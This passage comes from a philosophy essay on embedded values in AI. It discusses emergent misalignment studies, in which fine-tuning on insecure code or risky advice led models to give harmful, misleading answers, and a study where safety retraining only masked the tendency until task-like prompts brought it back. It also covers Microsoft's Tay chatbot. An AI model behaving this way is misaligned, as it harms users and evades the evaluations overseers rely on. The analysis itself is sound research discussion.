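The training examples do not have to be harmful either. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most negative votes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most positive votes caused some. The team also trained a model on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate changed during training. No schedule greatly reduced general misalignment without also teaching the advice less well. This suggests that general misalignment is not easy to avoid by adjusting the schedule, although the team tested this on only one model and one dataset.

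Emergent misalignment bears on the causal sense of an embedded value and is a serious problem for an account that requires intention, such as van de Poel's. Betley's team deliberately taught a model to write bad code, but no example taught it to give harmful answers to bored people. By van de Poel's definition, the model therefore embodies no disvalue of harmfulness or deception, however often it misleads people. Brey's account more plausibly implies that it does, provided that the bad answers recur in ordinary use. Klenk's condition that people must be trying to bring about the outcome is hard to apply here, because someone who says "I am bored" isn't trying to get harmful advice.

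The problem is also hard to repair. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to correct a GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code by training it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On the eight standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding task, the model again gave misaligned answers to two of the questions, though not most of the time.

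The extra training had therefore narrowed the conditions in which the tendency appeared without removing it. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have made the same mistake as an inspector who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars only in the laboratory.

### Do values arise between technology and society?

Johnson and Verdicchio would object to describing any of these values as embedded in a model. In their view, designers who think about values during their work too easily conclude that the finished product contains those values. They prefer the idea of *co-production*, in which technology and society continually shape each other. The meaning of values also changes in the process. In the 1970s, for example, people began to think that respect for persons in medicine required doctors to get patients' informed consent before using them in experiments.

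One of Johnson and Verdicchio's cases is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the way people wrote there. Some users joined forces to teach it offensive language, and it was soon posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that people might call Tay racist, but argue that the racism belonged to a system that included the users who taught it, not to the code. They add that Tay in turn influenced racism by giving it a new form.

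Nobody could have predicted the messages of Microsoft's chatbot Tay from its original code. Changing the code alone could not have guaranteed acceptable messages either, because what people find acceptable varies between societies and changes over time. The word "embedding" can misleadingly suggest that a value is a fixed thing that an engineer inserts.

But designs can differ in what they tend to do among the same people. If Microsoft had released a second chatbot that didn't learn from its users, the same people could have sent it the same abuse without teaching it to repeat any. Likewise, the models trained on secure code and those trained on insecure code came from the same society and answered the same questions, yet one version gave more bad answers than the other. Social attitudes explain why we call those answers bad, but not why the versions differed in how often they gave them.

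Johnson and Verdicchio could accept these comparisons and still say that people supply the values. Their objection would then be to the word "embedded", and it would not refute Brey's claim about tendencies. Microsoft would also still be responsible for the design decision to let Tay learn from people, even though it didn't choose what they would say.
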